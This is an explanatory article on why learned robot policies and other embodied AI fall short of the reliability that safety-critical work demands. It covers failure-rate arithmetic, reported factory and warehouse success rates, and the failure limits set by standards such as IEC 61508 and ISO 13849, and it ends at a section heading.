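# Reliability and error tolerance as limits on robots and other embodied AI in safety-critical settings

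## Why can a capable machine still be too unreliable to use?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a vehicle. Older industrial robots mostly repeat fixed movements in settings that engineers have arranged around them. Many newer machines run on a learned policy, which is control software that developers train on data, rather than write as rules, to turn sensor readings into movements. Often, an operator repeatedly steers the robot through a task such as folding a shirt or making coffee, and a neural network learns from these demonstrations to produce similar movements from similar camera images. The most capable policies, called vision-language-action models, build on models trained on internet text and images and take instructions in ordinary words.

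A machine can often do a task in a demonstration years before anyone lets it do that task unattended among people. Part of the explanation may be that capability, reliability and safety are different properties. Capability is whether a machine can do the task at all, which one genuine video can establish. Reliability is whether it does the task nearly every time, for as long as the job lasts. Safety is whether it avoids unacceptable harm, regardless of whether it completes the task.

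In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) judges today's best manipulation policies to be well below human reliability. They can fail in ways their designers may not foresee when the lighting, an object's shape or position, or the wording of an instruction changes.

Capability and reliability can also improve at different speeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as software agents, not robots, and ran every task five times. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. One of their measures scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the agent solves it. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks scores 1, and an agent that has an even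 chance on every task scores 0, though both average 50%. The first is far easier to use because its owner can assign it only the tasks it can do. A perfect agent would be reliable by definition, so enough capability would eventually close the gap, but until then average accuracy does not tell an owner which attempts will fail.

### Failure rates and their units

The entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines the term as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The interval can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance, and the entry requires engineers to state which. Electropedia's entry for reliability as a measure expresses this ability as R(t), the probability that a machine gets through an interval of length t without failing.

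The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, λ, the expected number of failures per unit of use. The probability of running until time t without a failure is then R(t) = exp(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. For a machine that staff repair and restart, the usual measure is the mean time between failures (MTBF). This is also 1/λ, counting only running time, if each repair restores the machine to its earlier condition. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives an example with λ = 0.01. If the unit is hours, the mean time to failure is 100 hours, but a machine has a 63% chance of failing before then and about a 92% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without a failure.

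NIST recommends the constant failure rate model for the long middle of a product's life, after early defects have appeared and before parts wear out. The model suits a learned policy less well than a bearing, because the policy's failure rate can change when someone moves a lamp or the developer installs new software.

Failure rates make sense per attempt for work that comes in separate tries, such as picks, deliveries or stitches, and per hour or per mile for continuous work, such as keeping balance or watching the road for people. Multiplying the rate per attempt by the number of attempts per hour gives the rate per hour. For example, a sorting arm that picks up a parcel every ten seconds makes 360 picks an hour. If it fails once in a thousand picks, it fails about once every 2.8 hours.

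Engineers often count reliability in "nines," where 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. The count means little without its unit. With three nines per pick, the sorting arm fails about three times a shift, but with three nines per shift it would fail once in a thousand shifts. The table applies this arithmetic to the arm and to longer tasks in which every step must succeed.

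| Success per attempt | Failures in an eight-hour shift (2,880 picks) | Mean running time between failures | Ten-step task succeeds | Fifty-step task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 288 | 100 seconds | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 29 | 17 minutes | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 2.9 | 2.8 hours | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 0.3 | 28 hours | 99.9% | 99.5% |

### Long tasks

The last two columns show the step probabilities multiplied together. Ten steps at 99% each give 0.99 to the tenth power, or 0.904, so a robot that looks nearly perfect on each movement fails about one ten-step job in ten. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives an example from laboratory robotics in which fifty steps at 98% each all succeed only 36% of the time.

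Multiplying the steps' success rates is valid only if the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. Real robots break that assumption in two ways. First, a shared fault such as a misaligned camera can ruin every step on one day and none on the next. Failures then cluster in a few bad runs, and more complete runs succeed than the average step rate would suggest. Second, one error can make another more likely. A robot that sets a cup down slightly crooked makes its next grasp harder, and Agia points out that a policy's own mistakes can lead it into situations unlike those it trained on. When errors compound this way, multiplying the rates overestimates how often complete runs succeed.

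A robot completes tasks much more reliably if it notices its mistakes and tries again. *Physical AI* models this with three probabilities for each step: p, that the first try works; d, that the robot detects a failure; and r, that one recovery attempt then succeeds. The step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)dr. With p = 0.99, d = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the chance of success rises from 99% to 99.72% for each step, and from 90.4% to 97.2% for a ten-step task. With the same d and r, the chance of completing the monograph's fifty-step task, where p = 0.98, rises from 36% to about 76%. Halving the initial error rate without any recovery would raise it only to 61%. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured on a robot.

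A robot can recover only from the failures it detects. If it misses one failure in ten, even flawless recovery removes only nine tenths of its failures, which adds one nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tests of one class of learned policy. It checks separately for erratic movement, which needs a fast response, and for a lack of progress, which is less urgent.

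The recovery term is the less dependable of the two, because a second attempt often runs into the same problem as the first. If a depth camera cannot see a glass vial, repeating the same grasp will miss it again. *Physical AI* therefore calls for recoveries that change the conditions behind the failure, with a new view or a different grip. A careless retry can also do harm. If a robot dispenses a drug and the confirmation message gets lost, repeating the command doubles the dose. Recovery also takes time, so a machine may eventually succeed at nearly everything and still produce little per hour.

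### What makes an error tolerable

The success rate a machine needs depends on the error tolerance of its setting, which is how many errors, and of what kinds, can occur before they cause harm or outweigh the machine's value. That tolerance depends on how severe an error is, whether anyone notices it, whether anyone can undo it, how often the task repeats and who is exposed.

A dropped parcel is usually easy to tolerate because it lies in plain view, its contents usually survive, and a worker or the robot itself can pick it up. Drops become a problem only through repetition, since dealing with them over thousands of picks becomes a full-time job for someone.

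When a robot delivers a hospital tray to the wrong patient, the harm depends largely on whether someone notices in time. The wrong lunch would not hurt most patients, but it could be dangerous to one with an allergy. A nurse who checks the name before the patient eats can correct the mistake, so that it causes only a delay. A robot with the same error rate would be less acceptable on a ward where nobody checks.

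Unlike a mistake with a parcel, a surgical robot's cut to an artery does harm even if it is detected promptly. The surgeon may see the bleeding at once and repair the vessel, but has little time to do so. There are far fewer operations than parcels, but each operation involves a great many movements, and a single bad one can injure the patient.

If a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian, nothing prompts it to try again, and the result may be fatal. The car and every other car running the same software also encounter pedestrians all day, and those pedestrians neither chose the ride nor benefit from it.

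Whether a machine is safe enough to use can depend solely on who is exposed to it. In a column for Communications of the ACM, safety engineer Nancy Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is less safe in the mall. Similarly, a fence around a robot arm improves safety by keeping people out of reach, without changing the arm's error rate.

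Human review can also raise tolerance for errors. Rabanser and colleagues observe that if an agent gets nine tasks in ten right, but nobody can tell in advance which one it will get wrong, people may still find it helpful as an assistant, though not fit to work alone. Coding assistants spread despite their errors because a programmer can read the output before it takes effect. Review helps less with robots because a person can rarely check the swing of a robot's arm in the half second before contact.

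### Task failures and dangerous failures

A task failure is an attempt that does not achieve its goal, whether or not it endangers anyone. A dangerous failure is one that can lead to injury, either because the machine acts harmfully or because a protective function, such as an emergency stop, does not work. Some failures are both, but either kind can occur without the other. A robot can repeatedly fail to grasp an object without putting anyone at risk, or complete a delivery after swinging a load past someone's head. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a plain completion rate counts such a delivery as a success.

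Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." To show that it is not sufficient, she cites the ferry *Herald*, which capsized with the loss of 193 lives. The people responsible for its design, cargo, schedule and operation each made sensible decisions given the information they had, but those decisions combined badly. A machine that halts whenever it is unsure can be safe without being reliable, because it constantly fails at its job but hurts no one. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load.

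Whether a robot pays for itself depends mostly on task failures. *Physical AI* proposes dividing all costs over a period, including human assistance, maintenance and spoiled material, by the number of valid results. The largest cost may be interventions, meaning any action by a person to correct, restart or take over from the machine. Suppose that each failed pick by the sorting arm takes a worker two minutes to fix. At 99% success, an hour's worth of picks needs about seven minutes of help, so one worker can look after eight arms. At 99.9%, the same worker could in principle look after eighty. At 90%, an hour's worth of picks needs 72 minutes of help, which is more than one full-time worker can provide, so the owner would do better to have the worker sort the parcels by hand.

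Dangerous failures mostly determine whether a robot is allowed to operate at all, and extra productivity does not make up for them. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a proposed test that a robot policy must pass before use, accepts a grasp success rate of 92% and lets the robot drop up to 3% of objects, but permits no collisions. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* applies the same rule more broadly. A high score elsewhere cannot offset a failure in safety, security, control over software updates or similar matters, whereas poor economics or heavy maintenance usually just lower the robot's value.

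Failing at a task can also put people in danger. A late delivery is usually just a task failure, but it can harm a patient if the cargo is blood for a transfusion. Task failures also bring people closer to the machine, such as when somebody has to reach in to clear a jam.

### Rare and unfamiliar situations

Suppose a robot succeeds in 99.9% of familiar situations but only half of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the situations it meets are unfamiliar, its overall success rate is 99.4%, and more than four fifths of its failures come from that 1%. Perfecting its performance in familiar situations would raise the overall rate only to 99.5%. In a building where 10% of situations are unfamiliar, the same robot would succeed only about 95% of the time.

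Agia argues that no amount of training data removes this problem entirely, because everyday surroundings are open-ended and keep changing. The problem is also hard to anticipate, because a change too slight for a person to notice can take a policy outside the conditions its training prepared it for. The resulting failures are often systematic, meaning that they originate in the design, software or training and recur whenever the same conditions do. Unlike wear in one robot's gripper, a gap in the training data is present in every robot that runs the policy.

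An average gives every failure the same weight, however severe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

Leveson distrusts the probabilities themselves. In her column, she reports that nearly every accident she has studied involved a system whose risk assessment had shown that the accident would not happen. She objects mainly to failure rates that engineers calculate in advance from component data, assuming that parts fail randomly and independently, because software and human decisions do not fail that way. Rates measured in actual operation avoid part of this objection because they include failures that no one thought to model. But they describe only the places and conditions where they were measured, and rarer failures take longer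 to appear.

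## How often do today's learned robots fail at factory and warehouse work?

Published success rates for learned robots range from about 50% to 99.99%. In 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the evidence for each task on robots' reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places. It found that robots do best at simple tasks in surroundings arranged for them. Nearly all the figures in its review, and in newer reports from car factories, come from companies that build, sell or use the robots. These companies choose which runs to publish, so their figures are probably at the high end of what a customer would see.

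### Picking and parcel sorting

Warehouse picking, in which an arm moves assorted goods from one container to another, is the only handling task that Epoch AI classes as in full commercial use. Epoch AI estimates its reliability at over 99% and possibly 99.9%. Failures are ten times as common at 99% as at 99.9%. The estimate is based on interviews with roboticists, not on a count of picks.

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage compartments, works at close to human speed in a zone that people stay out of. It requests human help when it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Epoch AI notes that purpose-built systems already work well on such simple jobs, so these results reveal little about how well general-purpose learned policies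 work.

The automation company Vention claims a 99% success rate on the first try for an arm that picks parts out of deep bins. Machine Design's *Physical AI Hype vs Reality* reports that the arm also kept up five parts a minute over three months of continual operation. Separate learned models find a part, work out its orientation and choose a grip, and planning software then computes the arm's path. Vention's chief executive, Etienne Lacroix, whose company sells this alternative to vision-language-action models, considers those models too slow and imprecise for manufacturers. At five parts a minute, a 1% miss rate means three misses an hour. The arm tries again after each miss, so the owner mainly needs to know how often the retry also fails, which the first-try rate does not measure.

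Parcel sorting is less advanced. The American company Figure published an uncut one-hour video of a humanoid turning parcels to expose their barcodes and moving them between conveyor belts. Figure claimed about 95% accuracy. Epoch AI judged that the robot worked at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed, and saw that it sometimes struggled but recovered without long stoppages. Figure has also streamed its robots sorting parcels for many hours, but it gave no formal success rate for that longer run, according to the Polish technology site Chip.pl (2026).

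### Cloth, cables and keys

Epoch AI judges that the strongest evidence of sustained robotic work on laundry comes from DYNA Robotics. One of its robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human interventions. That is about five bad folds in a day, but the robot could start the next napkin after a bad fold without human help. DYNA puts the robot's speed at about 60% of a person's. The robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, so a person would take about a minute per napkin at that ratio. This suggests that either the folds were elaborate or the robot was idle for part of the day.

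DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed quality checks. This sample is far larger and comes from paid work, but it still includes about 2,000 rejected towels. The acceptance rate also leaves out failed attempts, so a robot that needed three tries to fold each towel could get the same score.

The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. This is one of the harder tasks that any company says it has in production, because the connectors hang on cables that twist and sag. Epoch AI repeats the claim but does not say how many insertions it covers or how long the robots ran. It also cites a laboratory system that inserted four types of connector with 100% success, but those connectors were rigid and each insertion took 27 seconds.

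At the other end of the range, robots from the American company Physical Intelligence succeeded on average about 52% of the time at its "Olympic" tasks, which were chosen to be hard. One was unlocking a door with a key, which took the robot about five times as long as a person. For most of the tasks, the company collected less than nine hours of task-specific training data, so the 52% measures how well a general policy performs difficult skills with little practice. On easier work, the company reports success rates of 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans.

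### Xiaomi's car factory

The electronics and car maker Xiaomi is one of the few companies to have published success rates for the same factory job several months apart. In March 2026 it put two humanoids to work for three hours in its electric-car plant in Beijing, calling this an "internship," according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). Soha's *Robot hình người Xiaomi tự lắp ráp ô tô điện*, which gives a fuller account of Xiaomi's statement, says the robot takes self-tapping nuts from an automatic feeder and sets them on a fixture. Machinery on the line then tightens them into the car's cast floor.

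Placing a nut is hard for the robot because the nut's ridged interior makes it sit differently in the fingers each time, and a magnet in the equipment pulls on the parts. According to Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine*, the robot combines cameras with touch sensors in its fingertips because reflections or a blocked view can cause camera errors, and fingers brushing against each other can cause false touch readings.

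Xiaomi reported that the robots loaded both sides of the station successfully 90.2% of the time and met the line's fastest cycle of 76 seconds. At that pace, about 14 of the roughly 142 cycles in three hours would have failed, or one every 13 minutes. By July the company was reporting 98% success, compared with about 99% for people (TechNode, *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory*, 2026). If the cycle time stayed the same, the robots now failed about once every 63 minutes. Chip.pl calculates that in an eight-hour shift of about 379 cycles, the robots would fail nearly eight times and people fewer than four.

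Xiaomi repeated in its August 2026 results announcement that the success rate had risen from 90.2% to 98%. The sentence reporting this doesn't give the number of attempts, the length of the run or the number of interventions. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* adds that the July report omitted the cycle time, the uptime and how autonomous the robots were. Without the cycle time, readers can't tell whether Xiaomi raised the success rate partly by letting the robots work more slowly. Chip.pl asks how often the robots needed servicing and whether the rate would hold for weeks as batches of parts change.

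The comparison with people is also hard to interpret. Xiaomi's rate covers loading both sides of the station. If a failure on either side fails the whole cycle, and the two sides fail independently, then each side succeeded about 95% of the time in March and 99% in July. The robots in July would then match people if the human figure is per side, but would fail twice as often if it is per cycle. TechNode calls the human figure a "qualification rate," which might also mean the share of finished work that passes inspection, after any corrections.

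In July Xiaomi also introduced two new jobs, folding empty parts bins and sorting side panels for the car's center console, and reported 90% success at each. The robot must lift the large, flexible panels out of a container and slot them into a rack. When a panel jams, the robot detects the resistance, shifts its grip and tries again. Xiaomi called this the first long-duration continuous work by a humanoid on flexible parts in a car factory. The uninterrupted video it released ran for 15 minutes, according to *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (辛, 2026), an admiring account on a Chinese technology site.

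Xiaomi followed with a much longer run in November, when it published a video of two humanoids sorting panels for a full shift. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026), the company says the robots met the station's production needs for the whole day. The video condenses the work into six minutes, Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* reports, and a counter shows 8 hours and 5 minutes of operation, with stops to recharge after about three hours and again after six. Xiaomi did not say how long the stops lasted, so the counter does not show the total elapsed time or whether the station kept pace while a robot was charging.

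At one point a robot drops a panel, and a third robot, with a human-shaped upper body on wheels, picks it up. This recovery is a good sign for autonomy because no person had to step in, although it took an extra machine. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) reports that Xiaomi withheld details including the number of panels sorted, the success rate over the shift and whether people intervened. The November run therefore shows that the robots can keep working for a shift, but not that they have improved on July's 90%.

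### Other factory robots and their breakdowns

Figure's trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, lasted far longer. In *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*, the Kommersant commentator Леви writes that the Figure 02 humanoid loaded over 90,000 parts in 11 months, with accuracy above 99% and no operator interventions during a shift. These figures are second-hand and may be targets for each shift rather than measured averages. An accuracy just above 99% would still allow nearly 900 failures, or about four per working day. If nobody intervened, the robot must have corrected its own mistakes or the line must have tolerated them.

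According to the same commentary, Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility, had a 98% success rate at handling storage bins after a year and a half at a warehouse of the logistics company GXO. Digit mostly carries and stacks bins, and its paying customers include GXO, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm and the parts maker Schaeffler. But TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* describes the deployments of Digit and Figure's robots as closer to narrow pilots than to broad production.

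The Chinese robot maker AgiBot claims the highest success rate. During a broadcast lasting several days, its G2 robots worked for more than 64 hours on a tablet production line, performed 64,828 operations and, by the company's count, succeeded at 99.99% of them. That implies about six failures. Chip.pl warns against comparing this with Xiaomi's 98%, because AgiBot used several robots, gave them different tasks and counted differently. Each tablet needed three or four operations, so the robots handled far fewer than 64,828 tablets. Clubic adds that the line was set up for the demonstration, whereas Xiaomi's robots worked in an operating car plant.

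Success rates are easier to compare when converted into time between failures. The table does this for the runs with enough published detail.

| Robot and task | Reported success | Time per attempt | Average time between failures | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, loading nuts (March) | 90.2% | 76 seconds | 13 minutes | Soha |
| Vention, bin picking | 99% on first try | 12 seconds | 20 minutes, before retries | Machine Design |
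| Xiaomi, loading nuts (July) | 98% | 76 seconds, if unchanged | 63 minutes | TechNode |
| DYNA, folding napkins | 99.4% | about 100 seconds | 4.7 hours | Epoch AI |
| AgiBot, tablet production | 99.99% | about 3.6 seconds across all robots | about 10 hours across all robots | Chip.pl |

Vention's arm has a higher success rate than Xiaomi's humanoids had in July, but it works so much faster that it has three times as many misses in the same amount of time.

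None of these rates covers mechanical breakdowns, about which companies have published very little. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said in March that the mean time between failures was steadily improving, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026). Four months later, Леви noted that the company had still not disclosed how long its robots run between failures. Hands are one likely weak point. Jennifer Kwiatkowski of Robotiq, which has a commercial interest because it makes simple two-fingered grippers, told Machine Design that the many joints of a humanlike hand can make it fragile and costly to maintain. Half of the 66 independent joint movements in Xiaomi's latest humanoid are in its hands.

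### Why success rates mislead

Many published rates come from few attempts. Xiaomi's March figure is based on only about 142 cycles, so it could be several percentage points off the true rate by chance alone. Epoch AI cites a larger test, a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute that used 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The comparison found that pretrained policies matched or beat specialist policies on nearly all tasks.

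Test conditions can also make a robot look more reliable than it would be in a factory or warehouse. Epoch AI finds that many demonstrations seem to depend on controlled setups, a narrow range of objects and frequent resets, in which someone puts everything back in its starting position between attempts. Resets hide how one error leads to another. On a production line, a robot that knocks over a box has to make its next grasp with the box lying on its side.

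Human help can go unreported, and even when a company discloses it, the amount can be hard to measure. According to Estado de Minas, Tesla had people remotely operate its Optimus humanoids at its "We, Robot" event without telling the public beforehand. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual situations required a remote operator. If a company counts such cases as successes, its success rate measures the combined performance of the robot and the operator.

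Few results cover objects or places that the robot has not trained on. Physical Intelligence showed its robot opening only one lockbox and one door, and the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks. A fixed factory job may not need the flexibility to handle unfamiliar objects, but Epoch AI regards the lack of it as the main obstacle elsewhere. According to Леви, Xiaomi's robots raised their success rate in non-standard situations from nearly 37% to just over 63% during the factory trial. The commentary does not define these situations, and some may have been simulated. If the figure is roughly right, the robots still failed more than a third of the time when something unusual happened, although their headline success rate was 98%.

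A success rate also doesn't show how much engineering work went into fitting a general model to a particular robot. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that this work can differ greatly between two systems with the same rate. Engineers may have to calibrate the arm, translate the model's outputs into commands the robot can carry out, and tune how hard it presses on things. A buyer has to repeat some of that work for each new type of robot, so a rate that took months of tuning is worth less than the same rate achieved without any.

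Their survey also found a gap in the research. Three researchers independently sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the main kind of work that remains when someone runs them on a new robot. After settling their disagreements, they placed none of the 21 under safe stopping and recovery. All three initially agreed on only 10 of the 21, but most of the disputes were over whether the remaining work was calibration or physical contact. Domae and colleagues conclude that stopping safely and resuming work have not yet become a central aim of research on these models. This omission is serious for an owner because the cost of a failure depends on how long it takes to get the robot working again.

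### How many robots can one attendant serve?

Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told Machine Design that "even a 99% success rate can be considered a failure" if the remaining 1% constantly needs human help. Generalizing the earlier staffing example of the sorting arm shows when he is right. If each robot fails f times per running hour and each recovery takes an attendant h hours, each robot takes up f × h hours of the attendant's time per running hour. One attendant can therefore keep at most 1 / (f × h) robots running.

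Xiaomi's 76-second cycle allows about 47 cycles an hour, so a 90.2% success rate means 4.6 failures an hour. If each failure takes five minutes to fix, one attendant can keep at most about 2.6 robots running. At 98% success, failures fall to slightly less than one an hour, and the limit rises to 12.7 robots. If the two robots in Xiaomi's trial shared a single cycle, these limits apply to stations rather than robots.

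The same calculation shows how much labor the robots save. At 90.2%, each cycle needs an average of 29 seconds of human attention, more than a third of the 76 seconds a person has to do the job by hand. At 98%, it needs six seconds. That improvement makes a robot that was a poor investment a plausible one, provided that it is cheap enough.

The five-minute recovery time is an assumption, and it affects the limits just as much as the failure rate does. If the attendant can put the nut in place and restart the robot within 30 seconds, the limits rise tenfold, to about 26 robots at 90.2% and 127 at 98%. Serious breakdowns lower the limits. If each robot also breaks down once every 100 running hours and the same person needs four hours to repair it, the limit at 98% falls from 12.7 robots to 8.4, although the published success rate has not changed.

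In practice, an attendant can serve fewer robots than the formula allows, because a robot may fail while the attendant is busy with another. If one attendant serves twelve of the 98% robots, failures occur at random, and recovery times vary around an average of five minutes, a standard queueing model predicts that about two robots will be stopped at any moment. Each failure will stop a robot for an average of 14 minutes, nine of them spent waiting for help. With six robots, the average stoppage is about seven and a half minutes. Waits grow longer still when failures cluster, as when a bad batch of nuts reaches every robot at once.

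On an assembly line, even a quick recovery may be too slow. A five-minute stoppage lasts about four of Xiaomi's cycles, so the cars behind the stopped station have to wait unless the factory keeps a stock of finished parts between stations. At a 98% success rate, such stoppages would take up about 7% of a station's time. A warehouse can tolerate the same failure rate much more easily because it can often send parcels to another arm while one is down.

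## What failure rates do safety standards require?

Safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail, meaning a function whose loss would raise the risk of injury, such as an emergency stop or a scanner that halts an arm when someone comes near. The limits range from one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, for minor hazards on factory machines, to about one in a billion flight hours, for failures that could destroy an airliner. The standards generally let the buyer decide how often a robot must place a nut or fold a towel correctly.

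### From a hazard to a limit

Engineers start from the injuries a machine could cause rather than from its error rate. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which will apply to robots sold in Europe from January 2027, sets out the usual steps. The manufacturer defines how people will use the machine, including foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, and estimates how severe and how likely each injury is. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to design the hazard out, then add protection such as guards or sensors, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. Protection that depends on a control system needs a failure limit, because control systems break down.

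Suppose a warehouse crane's ordinary controller runs it past the end of its track once every two years, and one overrun in five would injure someone. That makes one injury every ten years. If the highest tolerable rate is one injury every 5,000 years, the risk has to fall by a factor of 500. A separate switch that stops the crane can achieve this on its own if it fails on no more than one overrun in 500.

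IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such targets into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times as strict as the one before. One failure in 500 demands falls in SIL 2. The standard does not set the tolerable injury rate used in the calculation, because that is a judgment for society. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has suggested a maximum yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to an industry's hazards.

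The crane needs its switch only once every two years. Many robot safety functions, such as a light curtain that people cross every few minutes, are needed far more often. Once the curtain fails, the next person to cross it is unprotected, so the injury rate depends on how often the curtain fails and hardly at all on how often people cross it. For functions needed more than once a year, IEC 61508 therefore limits dangerous failures per hour instead of per demand. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists both sets of limits.

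Other standards use ratings instead of an explicit accident rate. ISO 13849, for machinery, assigns each safety function a required performance level (PL) from a to e, based on whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. When the injury would be serious and exposure is frequent, the function needs PL e if escape is hardly possible and PL d if it is possible.

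ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, rates hazards by severity, exposure and how easily a driver could keep control. Steering that suddenly locks to one side at highway speed gets the worst score on all three, so it falls under ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level.

The table gives the upper limit for each level. A year of continuous running is about 8,800 hours.

| Standard and level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Equivalent to one failure in | Failures per demand, at most |
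|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1 in 10 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 1 in 100 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| ISO 13849, PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | not used |
| ISO 13849, PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | not used |
| ISO 13849, PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | not used |
| ISO 13849, PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | not used |
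| ISO 13849, PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | not used |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D (hardware) | 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | not used |
| EU railway rules, failure that could kill many people | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years | not used |
| Airliners, each catastrophic type of failure | about 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years | not used |
| ISO 14971, medical devices | no set number | | |

### Aircraft, trains and medical devices

Regulators derived the aviation limit from accident records. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred types of failure that could destroy it, and divided this allowance equally among them. The limit of one in a billion per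 flight hour therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

European railway rules use the same one-in-a-billion figure, per operating hour, for a technical function whose failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths. They relax it to one in ten million where only a very small number of people could die. Railways have also applied broader tests to whole systems. Under French practice, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. A German principle allows a new technology to add no more than a twentieth to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, which is about two in 10,000 a year.

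ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, does not specify a required failure rate. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, estimates how likely a hazardous situation is and how likely that situation is to cause harm, and may weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to patients. A single limit for all devices would make little sense, since a patient may reasonably accept a risk from lifesaving robotic surgery that nobody would accept from a hearing aid. Without a number, though, it is harder for an outsider to say how reliable an autonomous medical machine has to be before a regulator will clear it.

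### What the limits cover

A PL d safety function may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours. The limit applies to functions such as the stop that keeps a robot's arm away from a worker. At the success rate Xiaomi reported in July, its robots fail to load their nuts about once an hour, but those failures don't count toward the limit because loading nuts is not a safety function.

The hourly failure limit for a safety function mainly covers random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks or a chip that burns out. Pilz's *IEC 62061– Safety integrity level (SIL)*, a summary of a machinery standard whose highest level is SIL 3, applies the limit specifically to these failures. Engineers can estimate how often these failures will occur because manufacturers test and track many identical components.

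The limit covers the whole chain from sensor to motor, and engineers add up the parts' failure rates, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains. Suppose a scanner has 80 dangerous failures per billion hours, the controller has 10, and the switches that cut the motor's power have 60. Each part would meet the SIL 3 limit of 100 by itself, but their total is 150, so the function only reaches SIL 2.

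Besides a low failure rate, ABB lists two conditions for earning a SIL, one on the hardware's structure and one on how engineers designed and built the function. The structural condition depends partly on the share of failures that either leave the machine safe or trigger an alarm. According to Pilz, when that share is between 60% and 90%, a device can reach at most SIL 1 if a single fault can disable it, SIL 2 if it keeps working after one fault, and SIL 3 if it keeps working after two. These rules guard against overconfidence in the calculated failure rate, because a second channel still helps if the first is less reliable than its data sheet states.

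Even strict limits permit many failures in a large fleet. If 10,000 robots each run 5,000 hours a year, a function at the SIL 2 limit would fail dangerously 50 times a year across the fleet. Most of those failures need not hurt anyone. A broken emergency stop, for example, does harm only if someone presses it before a self-test or an inspection finds the fault.

### How the standards treat software

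Software errors are systematic failures rather than the result of wear, so engineers cannot look up their rate in a table of component failure rates. The standards therefore control how software is developed. Engineers must write down what the software has to do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review the design and test the result. A higher SIL calls for more demanding methods.

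Aviation takes the same approach. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers of the most critical programs must show through testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome, but they do not have to estimate how many errors remain. IEC 62304, the medical device software standard, is even more cautious. As amended in 2015, it requires manufacturers to classify the software's risk by assuming that it will fail and considering how much harm would follow.

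A well-run development process makes errors less likely but does not measure how many remain. When a supplier describes software as SIL 3, the label means that the software was developed in a way suitable for a SIL 3 function, not that anyone observed it running for ten million hours without a dangerous failure.

### Why a learned policy fits badly

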